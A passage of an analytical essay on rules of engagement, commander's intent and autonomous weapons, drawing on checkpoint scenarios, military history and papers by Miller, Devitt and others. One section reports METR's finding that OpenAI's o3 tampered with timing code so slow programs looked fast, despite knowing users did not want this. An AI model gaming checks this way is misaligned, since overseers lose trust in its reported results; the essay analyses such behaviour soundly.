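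The rule set leaves unclear whether a robot that shoves a car off the road is using "violent force", although another rule assigns ground vehicles to "physical deterrence". It does not define "hostile intent". "Confirmed" could mean that one camera shows a gun or that an officer has checked the image and agrees. "Sensor evidence" might or might not include what a guard sees with his own eyes. The rule also omits hostile acts. A human reader would infer hostile intent from a man who is already shooting, but a program may need an explicit rule.

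The table compares the published rule with a rewritten one for soldiers at the west gate. The distances and speeds are invented.

| Part | Published rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may fire | Not stated | The guard commander on duty, or a soldier he orders to fire |
| Target | Not stated | One motor vehicle on the approach road |
| Place | Not stated | Between the stop line, 60 metres out, and the gate |
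| Period | Not stated | Until 06:00 tomorrow |
| Evidence | Hostile intent "confirmed by sensor evidence" | Guards have given a loudspeaker warning and fired a flare; the vehicle has then crossed the stop line; the speed radar reads above 30 km/h; the commander sees it still heading for the gate |
| Permission | Not stated | None needed beyond the guard commander's |
| Condition unknown | A separate rule says to monitor defensively if intent is ambiguous | Do not fire; lower the barrier, take cover and report |

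A separate rule would cover anyone who is already attacking. Two guards watching the same car would now nearly always agree on whether they could shoot at it.

They could still agree on the wrong answer. Suppose a father is driving his badly injured daughter to the checkpoint because he has heard the soldiers have a medic. She is screaming, so he doesn't hear the loudspeaker, and he doesn't know what the flare means. He crosses the stop line at 50 kilometres an hour and will reach the gate in a little over four seconds. Every condition holds, so the commander may fire and has almost no time to think of a reason not to.

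The same rule also misses some attackers. A suicide bomber who drives at 20 kilometres an hour, obeys every signal and stops at the barrier does not meet its conditions. The drafter could lower the speed limit to catch him, but then the rule would also cover many of the 400 harmless drivers who pass each day. An exception for medical emergencies would save the father only if the guards could recognise an emergency from 60 metres away, and a bomber could fake one.

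Physical barriers may work better than rewording the rule. Concrete blocks that force every car to weave through at walking pace would slow the father down, so a car that hit them at speed would be much stronger evidence of an attack. Cole and colleagues list such barriers among the measures that help a unit judge intent.

Rules can also conflict. In the published set, one rule requires at least one robot or drone at each gate "at all times". Another forbids redeploying all of them unless a confirmed threat requires it, which implies that the other gates may be left empty during a confirmed threat. Solanki and colleagues gave each rule a priority, but both of these are "High", so the priorities don't determine which one to follow. The drafter should have written "even during a confirmed threat" into the first rule or deleted the exception from the second.

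An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them. For example, another rule limits the robots to watching and reporting whenever they suspect that noncombatants are present. Read literally, it stops them from blocking an attacker's car if he has a child with him. Armed forces keep their real rules secret partly for this reason, but an enemy can still work out a speed threshold by sending cars at different speeds and noting which ones trigger a flare. The guards could move the stop line from day to day, though this would also confuse honest drivers who had learned where to stop.

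### What the checkpoint paper tested

Solanki and colleagues used their rules to test whether a language model, a program that generates text, could turn an operator's orders into commands for the robots. Before the model receives an order, another program compares the order's wording with the thirty rules and passes on the three closest matches. The model then writes a plan, and a "judge" checks the plan against the rules. The judge is the same model with different instructions, so it may well miss the same mistakes the planner makes.

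In the paper's worked example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate. The program selects rules about inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and protecting restricted zones, but not the rule on lethal force. That rule shares no words with the alert, which may be why the program left it out. Anyone drafting rules for such a system would have to make sure the model always receives the rules on force.

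The sample prompt also changes the rule on restricted zones. The full list forbids entering those zones unless there is a verified threat, while the prompt shortens this to an instruction to protect their access points. A robot given only the prompt might enter a zone that the full rule closes to it. The paper calls the prompt simplified, but a soldier's card could distort a rule in the same way.

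The team gave ten orders to each of four small models in a simulation. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded every time and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded in 80 per cent of cases according to the judge, and in 70 per cent under a stricter count that required every rule to be kept. One order was to send everything to the east gate. Some models obeyed and left the other gates unguarded. According to the paper, the judge could still accept such a result if overall monitoring continued.

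We can learn very little about opening fire from these results, because none of the ten orders called for force. With only ten orders, one failure also lowers a model's score by ten percentage points. Although 4.17 seconds is quick for planning a patrol, the father's car would cover almost the whole distance from the stop line to the gate in that time.

### Why machines find rules hard to follow

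Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons only have to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not perfectly. Schieman (2022), who taught at the US Military Academy, replied in *LAWS and the Law* that obeying law is harder than it looks, because people do much of what it requires without noticing. Schieman described three difficulties.

Some rules attach one exact action to one exact condition, while others, such as "treat people with respect", apply to many situations. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or only permit it. An autonomous weapon that treated permission to fire as an order would shoot everyone it was allowed to shoot.

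The meaning of words is another difficulty. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I tells forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that the rule's force depends entirely on "reasonable", whose meaning varies between communities. Depending on how high the standard is, the rule restricts an attacker severely or hardly at all.

Finally, rules rarely apply one at a time. Lawyers read a 1907 treaty's ban on killing enemies "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer would not guess from the text. Schieman's other example is vehicles that collect the wounded. The Geneva Conventions protect those that carry the red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles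 to recover weapons. Yet the purpose of protecting medical care would seem to cover some of those vehicles. A soldier or machine given only one of these rules would miss the conflict.

A careful drafter can reduce the first two difficulties by interpreting the rules beforehand. "Reasonable precautions" can become "two warnings and a flare", and "may fire" can come with a statement that nobody is required to fire. The third difficulty remains, because each new rule has to be consistent with all the others. Translating the rules into logic can expose some contradictions, but someone still has to decide how to resolve them.

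Schieman takes seriously the objection that a weapon need only behave lawfully, whether or not it understands any law. He answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but nobody could be sure how close, and the machine might fail in situations unlike its training. He expressed his doubts about what machines can do in the first months of ChatGPT. Language models have since become much better at handling ambiguous wording, which he had allowed might happen quickly. The worry about checking still applies, because even if a model usually reads "reasonable" as a lawyer would, an auditor has no fixed standard to measure it against.

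### How the mission changes what a rule can do

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph that gives his own views, Deveraux (2026) complains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without defining it. He proposes a checklist for each mission that sets flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. As he reads the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its task within such limits may not continue under the commander's "broader intent", so the written limits have to cover everything it may do alone.

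Drafters can come close to fully literal conditions in some protective missions. Deveraux imagines a swarm of small drones that hovers over a unit and rams enemy drones. The drafter can define the block of air, the hours and the kind of object to be rammed, and most mistakes would destroy a machine without killing anyone. The main danger is that the swarm hits friendly aircraft crossing the area, especially if the enemy is jamming signals. Deveraux would also let the commander stop supervising the swarm if the unit is in danger of being overrun. That condition is less literal, because two officers could easily disagree about when it is met.

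Literal conditions for denying an area to an enemy are harder to write on land than under water. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay on the seabed, detected submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them, but ignored surface ships. Its condition worked partly because civilians rarely travel by submarine. For a road that carries enemy supplies, Deveraux suggests armed drones that attack when they detect three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. An aid convoy or a tanker taking diesel to a hospital could also meet that condition. The drones would miss two lorries full of ammunition, and an enemy who worked out the condition would send lorries in pairs. Deveraux also suggests limiting an aerial minefield's targets to armoured or tracked vehicles, which would protect most civilian traffic but let ordinary supply lorries through.

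On missions to hunt important targets deep in enemy territory, how useful a literal rule is depends on how distinctive the target is. An air-defence radar gives off a recognisable signal. For command posts, Deveraux suggests looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital or a relief agency's camp might also fit that description. He would limit such searches to suspected enemy areas, which helps only if the suspicion is right.

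Deveraux prefers to forbid certain actions and let commanders decide the rest, because a short list of permitted targets would limit what the weapons can do. The Sanremo default, which bars whatever the rules leave out, is safer for a weapon that nobody can contact. Under it, a drafter who wants to permit only a certain type of radar has to describe just that radar, rather than think of every hospital, school and bus the weapon might encounter.

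## Stating the purpose behind the rules

The guards who saw the father speeding towards their checkpoint had a rule for when they could fire, but it didn't state what the checkpoint was for. Suppose their order had added, "Keep bombs away from the camp, and keep the road safe for local people." That would have given the guard commander a reason to prefer taking cover to shooting. He could hardly have thought it through in the four seconds he had left, but he could have done so before any car appeared.

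### Commander's intent and mission command

Armed forces call such a statement the commander's intent. It gives an operation's purpose and end state (what the situation should look like when the operation ends), so that subordinates can act well without new orders when events do not follow the plan. Under the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) and related manuals, it also covers the key tasks. A commander may add where he is willing to accept risk. He keeps the statement short enough for leaders two levels below him to remember.

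For an attack on a bridge, the purpose might be to let the division cross by Thursday. The key tasks would be to seize both ends and keep the span standing, and the end state would be a bridge open to traffic with the villagers still in their homes. A platoon that finds its assigned road mined may take another road or arrive late, but it may not blow up the bridge to keep the enemy off it, even if that is the quickest way to finish the fight.

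In mission command, a method built on such statements, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. The 2019 manual permits a subordinate to depart from an order only if it is unlawful, needlessly risks soldiers' lives or no longer fits the situation, and he must tell his superior as soon as possible. This freedom covers routes, timing and methods, but does not let him widen his permission to fire.

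The method came from the Prussian army, whose officers rethought their profession after Napoleon beat them in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, directed armies so large and scattered that his orders were often out of date when they arrived. He wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes his remark that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The method, called *Auftragstaktik* in German (roughly "mission tactics"), depended on long shared training, which let a captain guess what his colonel would want.

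Soldiers don't always receive the purpose along with the rules. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes how American rules pass through as many as nine levels of command before they reach a soldier's pocket card. The full operation order sets out the enemy situation and the commander's desired end state, with the rules of engagement in an appendix. At the lowest levels, troops get a list of what they shall, shall not and may do, with no reasons.

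### Goose Green, 1982

Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green, in the Falklands War, as a case where a detailed plan nearly led to disaster, an argument taken from Spencer Fitz-Gibbon's history *Not Mentioned in Despatches*. On 28 May 1982 a British parachute battalion attacked Argentine positions under a six-phase plan that set the order in which its companies would act. By daylight two companies were stuck in front of Argentine trenches. The battalion's commander, H. Jones, had turned down a suggestion that another company go round by the western shore, and he died soon afterwards while charging a trench.

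Chris Keeble, his second-in-command, dropped the sequence and let the company commanders find their own way forward. One company went along the beach, and the defenders on that side surrendered after anti-tank missiles hit their bunkers. Keeble then offered terms to the remaining garrison instead of storming the settlement, where the Argentines had shut more than 100 islanders in a hall. The garrison surrendered on 29 May.

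Keeble kept to the purpose of taking Goose Green and dropped the steps that no longer served it. Historians still argue about how far Jones's charge helped to break the defence, so the case is weaker evidence against detailed plans than Fitz-Gibbon suggests. The case also concerns how to attack, and nobody at Goose Green used the purpose to justify shooting someone the rules protected.

### How a stated purpose affects restraint

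A stated purpose can make soldiers hold their fire when a literal rule would let them shoot. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that tightened the standards for air strikes and told his troops that protecting civilians was central to winning. According to *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), American military analysts later found that the directive, and the emphasis commanders put on it, contributed to a fall in civilian casualties from air power. Because the directive both tightened the limits and gave a reason for them, the effect of the reason alone is unknown.

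Some subordinates applied the directive more strictly than McChrystal had written it. When General David Petraeus reissued it in August 2010, he forbade commanders to add restrictions without his approval. A captain who knows that his general cares most about preventing civilian deaths may refuse an air strike that the general would have allowed, and leave a patrol without help.

Knowing a mission's purpose can also weaken soldiers' restraint. Just Security recounts a New York Times investigation by Matthieu Aikins into killings of Afghan detainees by American special forces. Many of the operators worked at bases far from headquarters and came to believe that getting the mission done could justify breaking rules. They broke small rules first. One former officer said that whenever he broke one he felt "I have righteousness on my side". The operators may have understood the mission perfectly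 well, and they used that understanding as an excuse.

Whether a stated purpose restrains soldiers or gives them licence depends largely on the command climate, the shared sense in a unit of what its leaders really want, reward and overlook. Miller, a US Army lawyer, explains in *Command Responsibility* that commanders have a legal duty to set a climate that upholds the law of war. If a colonel writes "protect the population" in his order but asks his captains every evening only how many fighters they have killed, they will probably work to raise that number.

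Literal rules have this problem too. The soldiers in Shejaiya shot men with a white flag although the rules plainly forbade it. An investigator can at least establish whether a car had crossed a stop line, but he can't directly check what a sergeant believed his colonel wanted, and a sergeant in trouble has good reason to remember it in his own favour. Writing down the intent before an operation helps a little, because the sergeant then has to explain his shot in terms of a text that existed at the time.

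### "Stupid rules of engagement"

On 30 September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, spoke to several hundred generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia. "We also don’t fight with stupid rules of engagement," he said, and promised "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". In that passage he named no rule to cancel, but he expressed an attitude that every officer there could pass on.

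The ten directives Hegseth announced that day mainly concerned other things. In the Pentagon's own account, *Hegseth Announces Series of War Department Reforms in Sweeping Speech*, Olay described them as aimed at the department's people and culture, with changes to equal-opportunity procedures, fitness standards and mandatory training.

The clearest relaxation of limits on force came before the speech. In February 2025 Hegseth confirmed that he had eased restrictions on raids and air strikes abroad. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reported that the change let American forces target more people than just the leaders of terrorist groups. Within months of taking office he had also cut the staff who worked to prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90 per cent, according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade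 Hegseth To Change Course*. He also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) noted this after he repeated his phrase in the first days of the war with Iran.

After the speech, the public record shows changes around the rules more than in them:

- In March 2026 the standing rules of 2005 still appeared to be the American baseline.
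- In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but it also has new material on reducing civilian harm.
- By the summer, after the strike on the school in Minab, officials were considering whether to restore up to half of the civilian-harm posts. The proposal awaited Hegseth's signature.
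- On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for anti-drone weapons. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using such weapons, and leaves the rules for using them unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

The rules for particular missions are in classified appendices, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them commanders have rewritten. No published finding links a wrongful shooting to the speech. The speech's most likely effect is on the command climate. A soldier who hears "no stupid rules" from the top may conclude that there are now fewer rules, even if Hegseth only wanted better ones. The soldier may also remember that Hegseth, as a television host, lobbied President Trump on behalf of Matthew Golsteyn, a special forces major accused of killing a suspected insurgent, and that Trump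 then pardoned Golsteyn.

### What it means for software to act on intent

Officers now want machines to follow their intentions too. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior American special operations officer as saying troops must be careful that artificial intelligence "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Engineers can try to achieve this in two very different ways.

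Designers can work out the intention behind a rule themselves and build it into the weapon as measurable limits. The Phalanx gun's designers turned a captain's wish to protect his ship into conditions the gun's radar can check, such as speed and direction. The gun holds no description of that purpose, so it cannot detect when the conditions no longer serve the purpose.

Or they can write software that uses a commander's order, his earlier orders and the situation to infer what he wants. Suppose he tells the program to "deny the bridge to the enemy". The program estimates an 80 per cent chance that he wants the enemy stopped whatever the damage, and a 20 per cent chance that he also wants to use the bridge tomorrow. If demolition has a value of plus 10 under the first reading and minus 100 under the second, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or minus 12. The program should therefore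 leave the bridge standing and ask the commander, whereas a program that simply acted on the most likely reading would blow it up.

The numbers are invented, and a real program's estimates would be only as good as its information about the commander. A captain who has served under him for two years knows a great deal that never appears in an order. The calculation also depends on the program trying to do what the commander wants, and ensuring that is a separate problem.

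### Satisfying an instruction and defeating its purpose

Programmers usually have to give a system something it can measure in place of the purpose. When the system scores well on the measure without serving the purpose, researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking if the score is used to train or grade the system. For example, air-defence software rewarded for leaving no unidentified aircraft on the screen could earn the reward by identifying aircraft more carefully, or by labelling every doubtful contact hostile.

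Language models have done similar things in tests. In June 2025, the testing organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that it had given OpenAI's model o3 tasks such as making a program run faster. In some runs the model tampered with the code that measured the time, so that a slow program appeared fast. When the testers then asked it whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. Telling it beforehand to solve the task in the intended way did little to stop the cheating.

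The result rules out the explanation that the model misunderstood. Training probably accounts for the gap between what the model says and what it does. Developers train a model to give good answers about a purpose and also to complete tasks, often with an automatic check that awards the score. If tampering passes the check during training, the model becomes more likely to tamper, whatever it would write about tampering when asked. An officer testing a planning system therefore needs to see what it does when a shortcut is available, because asking it to explain his intent tests the wrong ability.

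How far METR's findings apply to weapons depends on the software. A model working on a computer can run commands, edit files and look for ways round an obstacle. A missile's target seeker can do little more than compare what it senses with a stored profile, and it cannot rewrite its own score. It will fail in other ways, for instance by mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. The findings are much more relevant to language models that plan missions or direct groups of drones, like those in the checkpoint simulation by Solanki and colleagues. Even there, failure rates from coding tasks are weak evidence of how often a model would fail at military planning. Enemies would also try to provoke failures, which a user who wants faster code has no reason to do.

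### Miller: machines that carry out a commander's intention

The American government has long preferred to speak of intention instead of control. At the Geneva talks in March 2019, its delegate complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". He said the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators.

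Miller, giving his own views in 2021, tried to reconcile the two. He observes that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger. The law holds them responsible for how they plan an operation, train their forces, limit the use of force and respond to violations. He therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet those responsibilities. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

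His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, choose hours with little traffic and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might have to add protected areas around hospitals and religious buildings. If it still could not tell tanks from civilian vehicles there, a person would have to supervise it, or she could send helicopters instead. In case jamming cuts the link to the supervisor, she should decide beforehand whether the weapon carries on or stops attacking.

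None of this requires the weapon to understand her. In Miller's account, the machine receives her "intention" as places, times and prohibitions, much like the limits that Directive 3000.09 requires. These are useful because someone can test each one, but they include only the part of her intention that she thought to write down.

Miller's remedies for that gap apply mainly after an incident. If the weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, the commander may have broken no law, just as she would not be guilty if a guided bomb went astray through an unexpected fault. But she must report the incident and make sure someone investigates it. If she keeps using the weapon as before and the same thing happens again, she may be criminally liable. Investigators will need software that shows them why the weapon acted as it did. Without it, Miller thinks, commanders will probably have to restrict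 the weapon severely or give it up.

He argues that an action can be unforeseeable only the first time. That argument suits a faulty guidance unit, which fails in much the same way each time. But a system that has learned from examples may make one mistake in snow and an unrelated one at a funeral procession, and a commander could claim that each was the first of its kind and therefore unforeseeable.

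### Devitt: decisions recorded before deployment

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, notes that some autonomous systems act faster than people can think, others drift through the ocean for longer than anyone could pay attention, and swarms do too many things at once for a person to follow. She therefore proposes that commanders do the thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

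The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast actions, such as a response to a cyber attack, and speed up slow ones, such as an undersea patrol, until a person could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a document that covers, among other things:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
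- the terrain, weather and other conditions under which the directive holds
- the permitted missions and their limits
- the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks
- who answers for which of the system's functions
- what the system must record for a later review

Once deployed, the system compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and takes the actions authorised for them. When contact resumes, it reports what it did. Devitt expects such orders to be longer and more analytical than orders for people, who can interpret a short instruction sensibly. In this respect her method is nearly the reverse of Moltke's. The directive states the purpose, but the machine acts on the scenarios and actions that people have worked out from it.

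A directive also morally binds the commander only if she knew what she was signing. Devitt borrows this condition from medicine, where a directive carries more legal weight if the patient had long, well-informed talks with doctors. A commander who saw only the favourable test results would not be truly responsible for what followed.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has worked badly. Much of the evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system will not change its mind about the agreement. But a hospital has doctors and relatives at the bedside who can decide what the patient would have wanted in a situation the directive doesn't cover,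 while a weapon that has lost contact has nobody to make that judgment.

### An earthquake on the road

Suppose a commander sends Miller's tank-hunting weapon to a ten-kilometre stretch of road between 2 and 4 in the morning. Her purpose is to stop enemy tanks from reaching the front before dawn. Roadblocks keep civilians away, and the enemy is jamming the radio link. At 2.40 an earthquake flattens a nearby village. The soldiers at the roadblocks leave to help, families come out onto the road, and enemy crews use their tanks to drag beams off collapsed houses.

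A helicopter crew that knew the commander's purpose would probably see that these tanks were not going to the front, notice the families and hold fire. The weapon detects only that they are tanks within the area and time period set for the attack.

Under Miller's model, the outcome depends on what the commander told the weapon to do if it lost its link. If she told it to stop attacking, the villagers are safe, although she was thinking of jamming and not of earthquakes. If she let it continue because she expected the road to be empty, it fires on them. Her limits on place and time confine the deaths to one road and the next 80 minutes. An investigation may later clear her and teach others to check that roadblocks are still manned, but it can't prevent these deaths.

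Under Devitt's approach, the outcome depends on how the planners described the conditions, and they probably did not simulate an earthquake. If they wrote that the directive holds only while no one is on foot within 200 metres of a target, and the sensors can detect people at night, the weapon holds fire even though it has not detected the earthquake itself. If they described only tanks, the place and the hours, every condition is still met and the directive still holds. The commander's recorded goals would help only if the software could reason from them and then act on its conclusion, and METR's results give little reason to rely on that.

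Both methods therefore protect the villagers only through a general instruction to stop when something in the surroundings is unexpected. Devitt herself doubts that a system can reliably recognise when its own readings have become untrustworthy, so the instruction has to refer to things the system can measure, such as people nearby or a lost radio link. An enemy who learns of the instruction can send people onto the road or jam the radio, then drive his tanks through. A commander can usually accept that risk for a weapon that can attack the same tanks the next night, but she may not accept it for the gun that protects her ship.

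## Combining the two: when purpose may stop fire and when it may permit it

A drafter who gives a soldier or a weapon both exact conditions and a stated purpose has to decide what happens when the two conflict. At the checkpoint, the literal conditions allowed the guards to shoot the father with the injured daughter but not the bomber who drove up slowly, while the purpose supported the opposite decision in both cases.

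### The four cases

| Literal conditions | Purpose | Example | What a soldier should do | What a machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Favours firing | A bomber speeds past the stop line | Fire if nothing less will stop the car | Fire, if a commander has authorised it to do so |
| Met | Opposes firing | The father speeds past the stop line | Hold fire, take cover and report | Hold fire and alert a person |
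| Not met | Favours firing | A bomber approaches slowly | Hold fire, take cover and ask for permission, unless the rule on self-defence applies | Hold fire and alert a person |
| Not met | Opposes firing | An ordinary driver stops at the barrier | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The table follows an asymmetric rule in which firing requires the literal conditions to be met, and purpose can only be a reason not to fire. A guard may hold his fire if he sees a screaming child in the speeding car, but he may not shoot the slow driver on suspicion alone, even to protect the camp.

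The closest published design is a weapon with "minimally-just artificial intelligence" (MinAI), which Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. People choose the target and order the strike. Software in the weapon then looks for protected symbols such as a red cross, protected places and signs of surrender, and calls off the strike if it finds one that the planners did not expect. The software cannot pick a target or start an attack.

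Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which reasons about everything the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit, including proportionality. The governor can also stop fire. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes how the software replaces a forbidden lethal response with no response, then notifies the planning software and the operator. But the governor must interpret much more than MinAI does, and Galliott and Scholz think such complex moral reasoning is more likely to introduce fatal errors.

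MinAI works from a short fixed list, not from a commander's purpose. The present author proposes extending its one-way design to a stated purpose, and to soldiers as well as machines. The arguments about this proposal below are also the author's own unless attributed to someone else.

### Why purpose should only withhold fire

The fact that a killing cannot be undone is a good reason to hold fire only when waiting leaves the defenders another chance to shoot. A soldier who sees a tank on a road at night can often wait a minute and decide with better information. The reason is much weaker when a missile is eight seconds from a ship, because the deaths of the crew cannot be undone either.

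People can also misread or twist a purpose more easily than an exact condition, as the special forces operators in Afghanistan did when they treated the mission as an excuse. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, describe a similar danger in the law. If humanitarian lawyers derive new duties from the general principle of humanity, military lawyers may likewise stretch the principle of military necessity to justify attacking a militant group's financial assets or refusing to let relief operations in. A sergeant could also misread or stretch "keep bombs away from the camp". If purpose can only be a reason to withhold fire, his misreading may let an attacker through, but it cannot make a target of someone the literal rule protects.

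The remaining argument is that two checks fail together less often than one fails alone. Suppose 10,000 harmless contacts approach a force and the literal conditions wrongly permit fire on 2% of them, or 200. If the purpose check fails to stop fire in 10% of those cases, fire is still permitted on 20 contacts, or 0.2% of the total.

That tenfold improvement depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. If both fail on the same contacts, all 200 errors remain and the rate is still 2%. If false reports that fool both checks cause half of the 200, the purpose check misses those 100 and ten of the others, which leaves 110, or 1.1%. Such shared failures are likely, because a crew that believes a friendly jet is a missile will also believe that shooting it down serves the purpose of protecting the ship. In that case, the purpose check helps only if someone can question the report itself,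 as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

### What the second check costs

The checks will also block some justified shots. Suppose the literal conditions block 3% of them and the purpose check, independently, blocks 5%. Then 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.15%, of justified shots pass both checks, and the force loses the other 7.85%.

A force could instead let either check permit fire. Suppose the purpose check, used alone, would wrongly permit fire on 10% of all harmless contacts. If the two checks err independently, the three arrangements compare as follows:

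| What fire requires | Harmless contacts wrongly cleared for fire | Justified shots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Literal conditions only | 2% | 3% |
| Both checks | 0.2% | 7.85% |
| Either check | 11.8% | 0.15% |

Letting purpose permit fire nearly eliminates missed defences but multiplies wrongful fire by almost six. Requiring both checks cuts wrongful fire to a tenth and more than doubles missed defences.

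As in the radar example, the best arrangement depends on how many of the contacts are attackers. If ten of a hundred contacts are attackers and the rest are harmless, adding the purpose check to the literal conditions prevents about 1.6 wrongful shootings and causes about 0.5 missed defences. The check is then worth having unless a missed defence is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful shooting. In a mass raid with ninety attackers and ten harmless contacts, the check prevents only 0.18 wrongful shootings and causes about 4.4 missed defences, so it is worth having only if a wrongful shooting is at least about 24 times as bad as a missed defence. If the same false reports satisfy both the literal conditions and the purpose check, the purpose check prevents no wrongful shootings but still blocks justified shots.

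### Missed defences and an enemy who exploits restraint

The percentages could understate the strain on defenders, because people who hesitate already have reasons to wait. A duty to consider the purpose would have given the officer who held back on the Stark one more thing to think about.

A commander can limit this drawback by applying the purpose check only where there is time for it. With a gun that protects a ship from missiles in open sea, he can consider the purpose when deciding whether to switch it on, then let it work from literal conditions. At the checkpoint, concrete blocks would give the guards time for the check. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, point out that a malfunctioning monitor that cannot authorise force does less harm than a malfunctioning autonomous weapon. That is generally true of wrongful fire,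 but a faulty monitor that blocks a ship's missile defence could still get the crew killed.

An enemy can also exploit the check, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz say this deception is unlawful but concede that many fighters ignore the law, so they propose comparing suspicious sites with the Red Cross's own information. Because the symbol is conspicuous by design, surveillance could also detect repeated attempts to misuse it. If a vehicle bearing the symbol attacks the incoming weapon, it is not behaving like a protected object and the check is no longer needed.

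Deceptions that people cannot see are harder to counter. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and image-recognition software mistook it for a 45-mph speed-limit sign every time. Someone could similarly paint a red cross that a weapon recognises but people do not notice, or disguise a real one so that the weapon misses it. When another team repeated the experiment with software that first had to find the sign in the wider scene, as a weapon would, the software recognised the sign every time. Galliott and Scholz call for more research and want the code and images made public so that anyone can test them, though this would also help an enemy find a disguise that works.

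How much the deception matters again depends on the time available. An attacker who calls off a strike on a disguised lorry can check the site and strike the next day, but a defender deceived in the same way about a car bomb may be dead by then.

### Self-defence

The asymmetric rule leaves the right of self-defence intact if the drafter writes that right as a separate, literal permission. The guards may then shoot the slow bomber as soon as he attacks, whatever his speed.

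Hostile intent is more difficult because it has to be inferred. A guard who wants to shoot a driver to protect the camp can claim that he sensed hostile intent, making purpose a ground for firing again. A drafter can make this harder by requiring the guard to name what he saw, such as wires running from the dashboard to the driver's hand, but no list of such signs will cover everything a reasonable guard might find threatening.

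A machine's veto should also be weaker when a soldier's own life is at stake. It would be hard to defend a device that detected a red cross behind a gunman and so locked the rifle of the soldier he was shooting at. The soldier may still choose not to shoot back if he might hit a patient. Grimal and Pollard note that it is arguably acceptable for an uncrewed weapon to hesitate, since no operator is directly at risk. This reasoning does not apply to a machine that guards people.

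### When a soldier must refuse an order

A soldier who holds his fire when the rules merely permit him to shoot disobeys nobody, unless a superior has ordered him to shoot.

Under customary law, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one that an ordinary person would immediately recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who obeys such an order is criminally responsible for what he does. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows superior orders as a defence only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

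The law does less to protect the soldier who refuses. According to Grimal and Pollard, a draft of Additional Protocol I would have prohibited punishing anyone for refusing an order to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or the protocol, but the provision failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. A soldier who refuses an order that a court later finds lawful may go to prison.

Countries also disagree about which orders a soldier may refuse. American and British manuals tell soldiers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. Germany goes further and lets soldiers refuse an order that violates human dignity, that is of no use for service, or that they cannot reasonably be expected to carry out.

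Two officers who objected to the war in Iraq were treated very differently. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on an information technology project that might have supported the war. The court based the acquittal on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience. In 2006 the American lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. The court at his trial did not let him argue this, and he eventually left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. Both men objected to taking part in a war rather than to firing a particular shot, so their cases are only an indirect guide to what would happen to a guard at a checkpoint.

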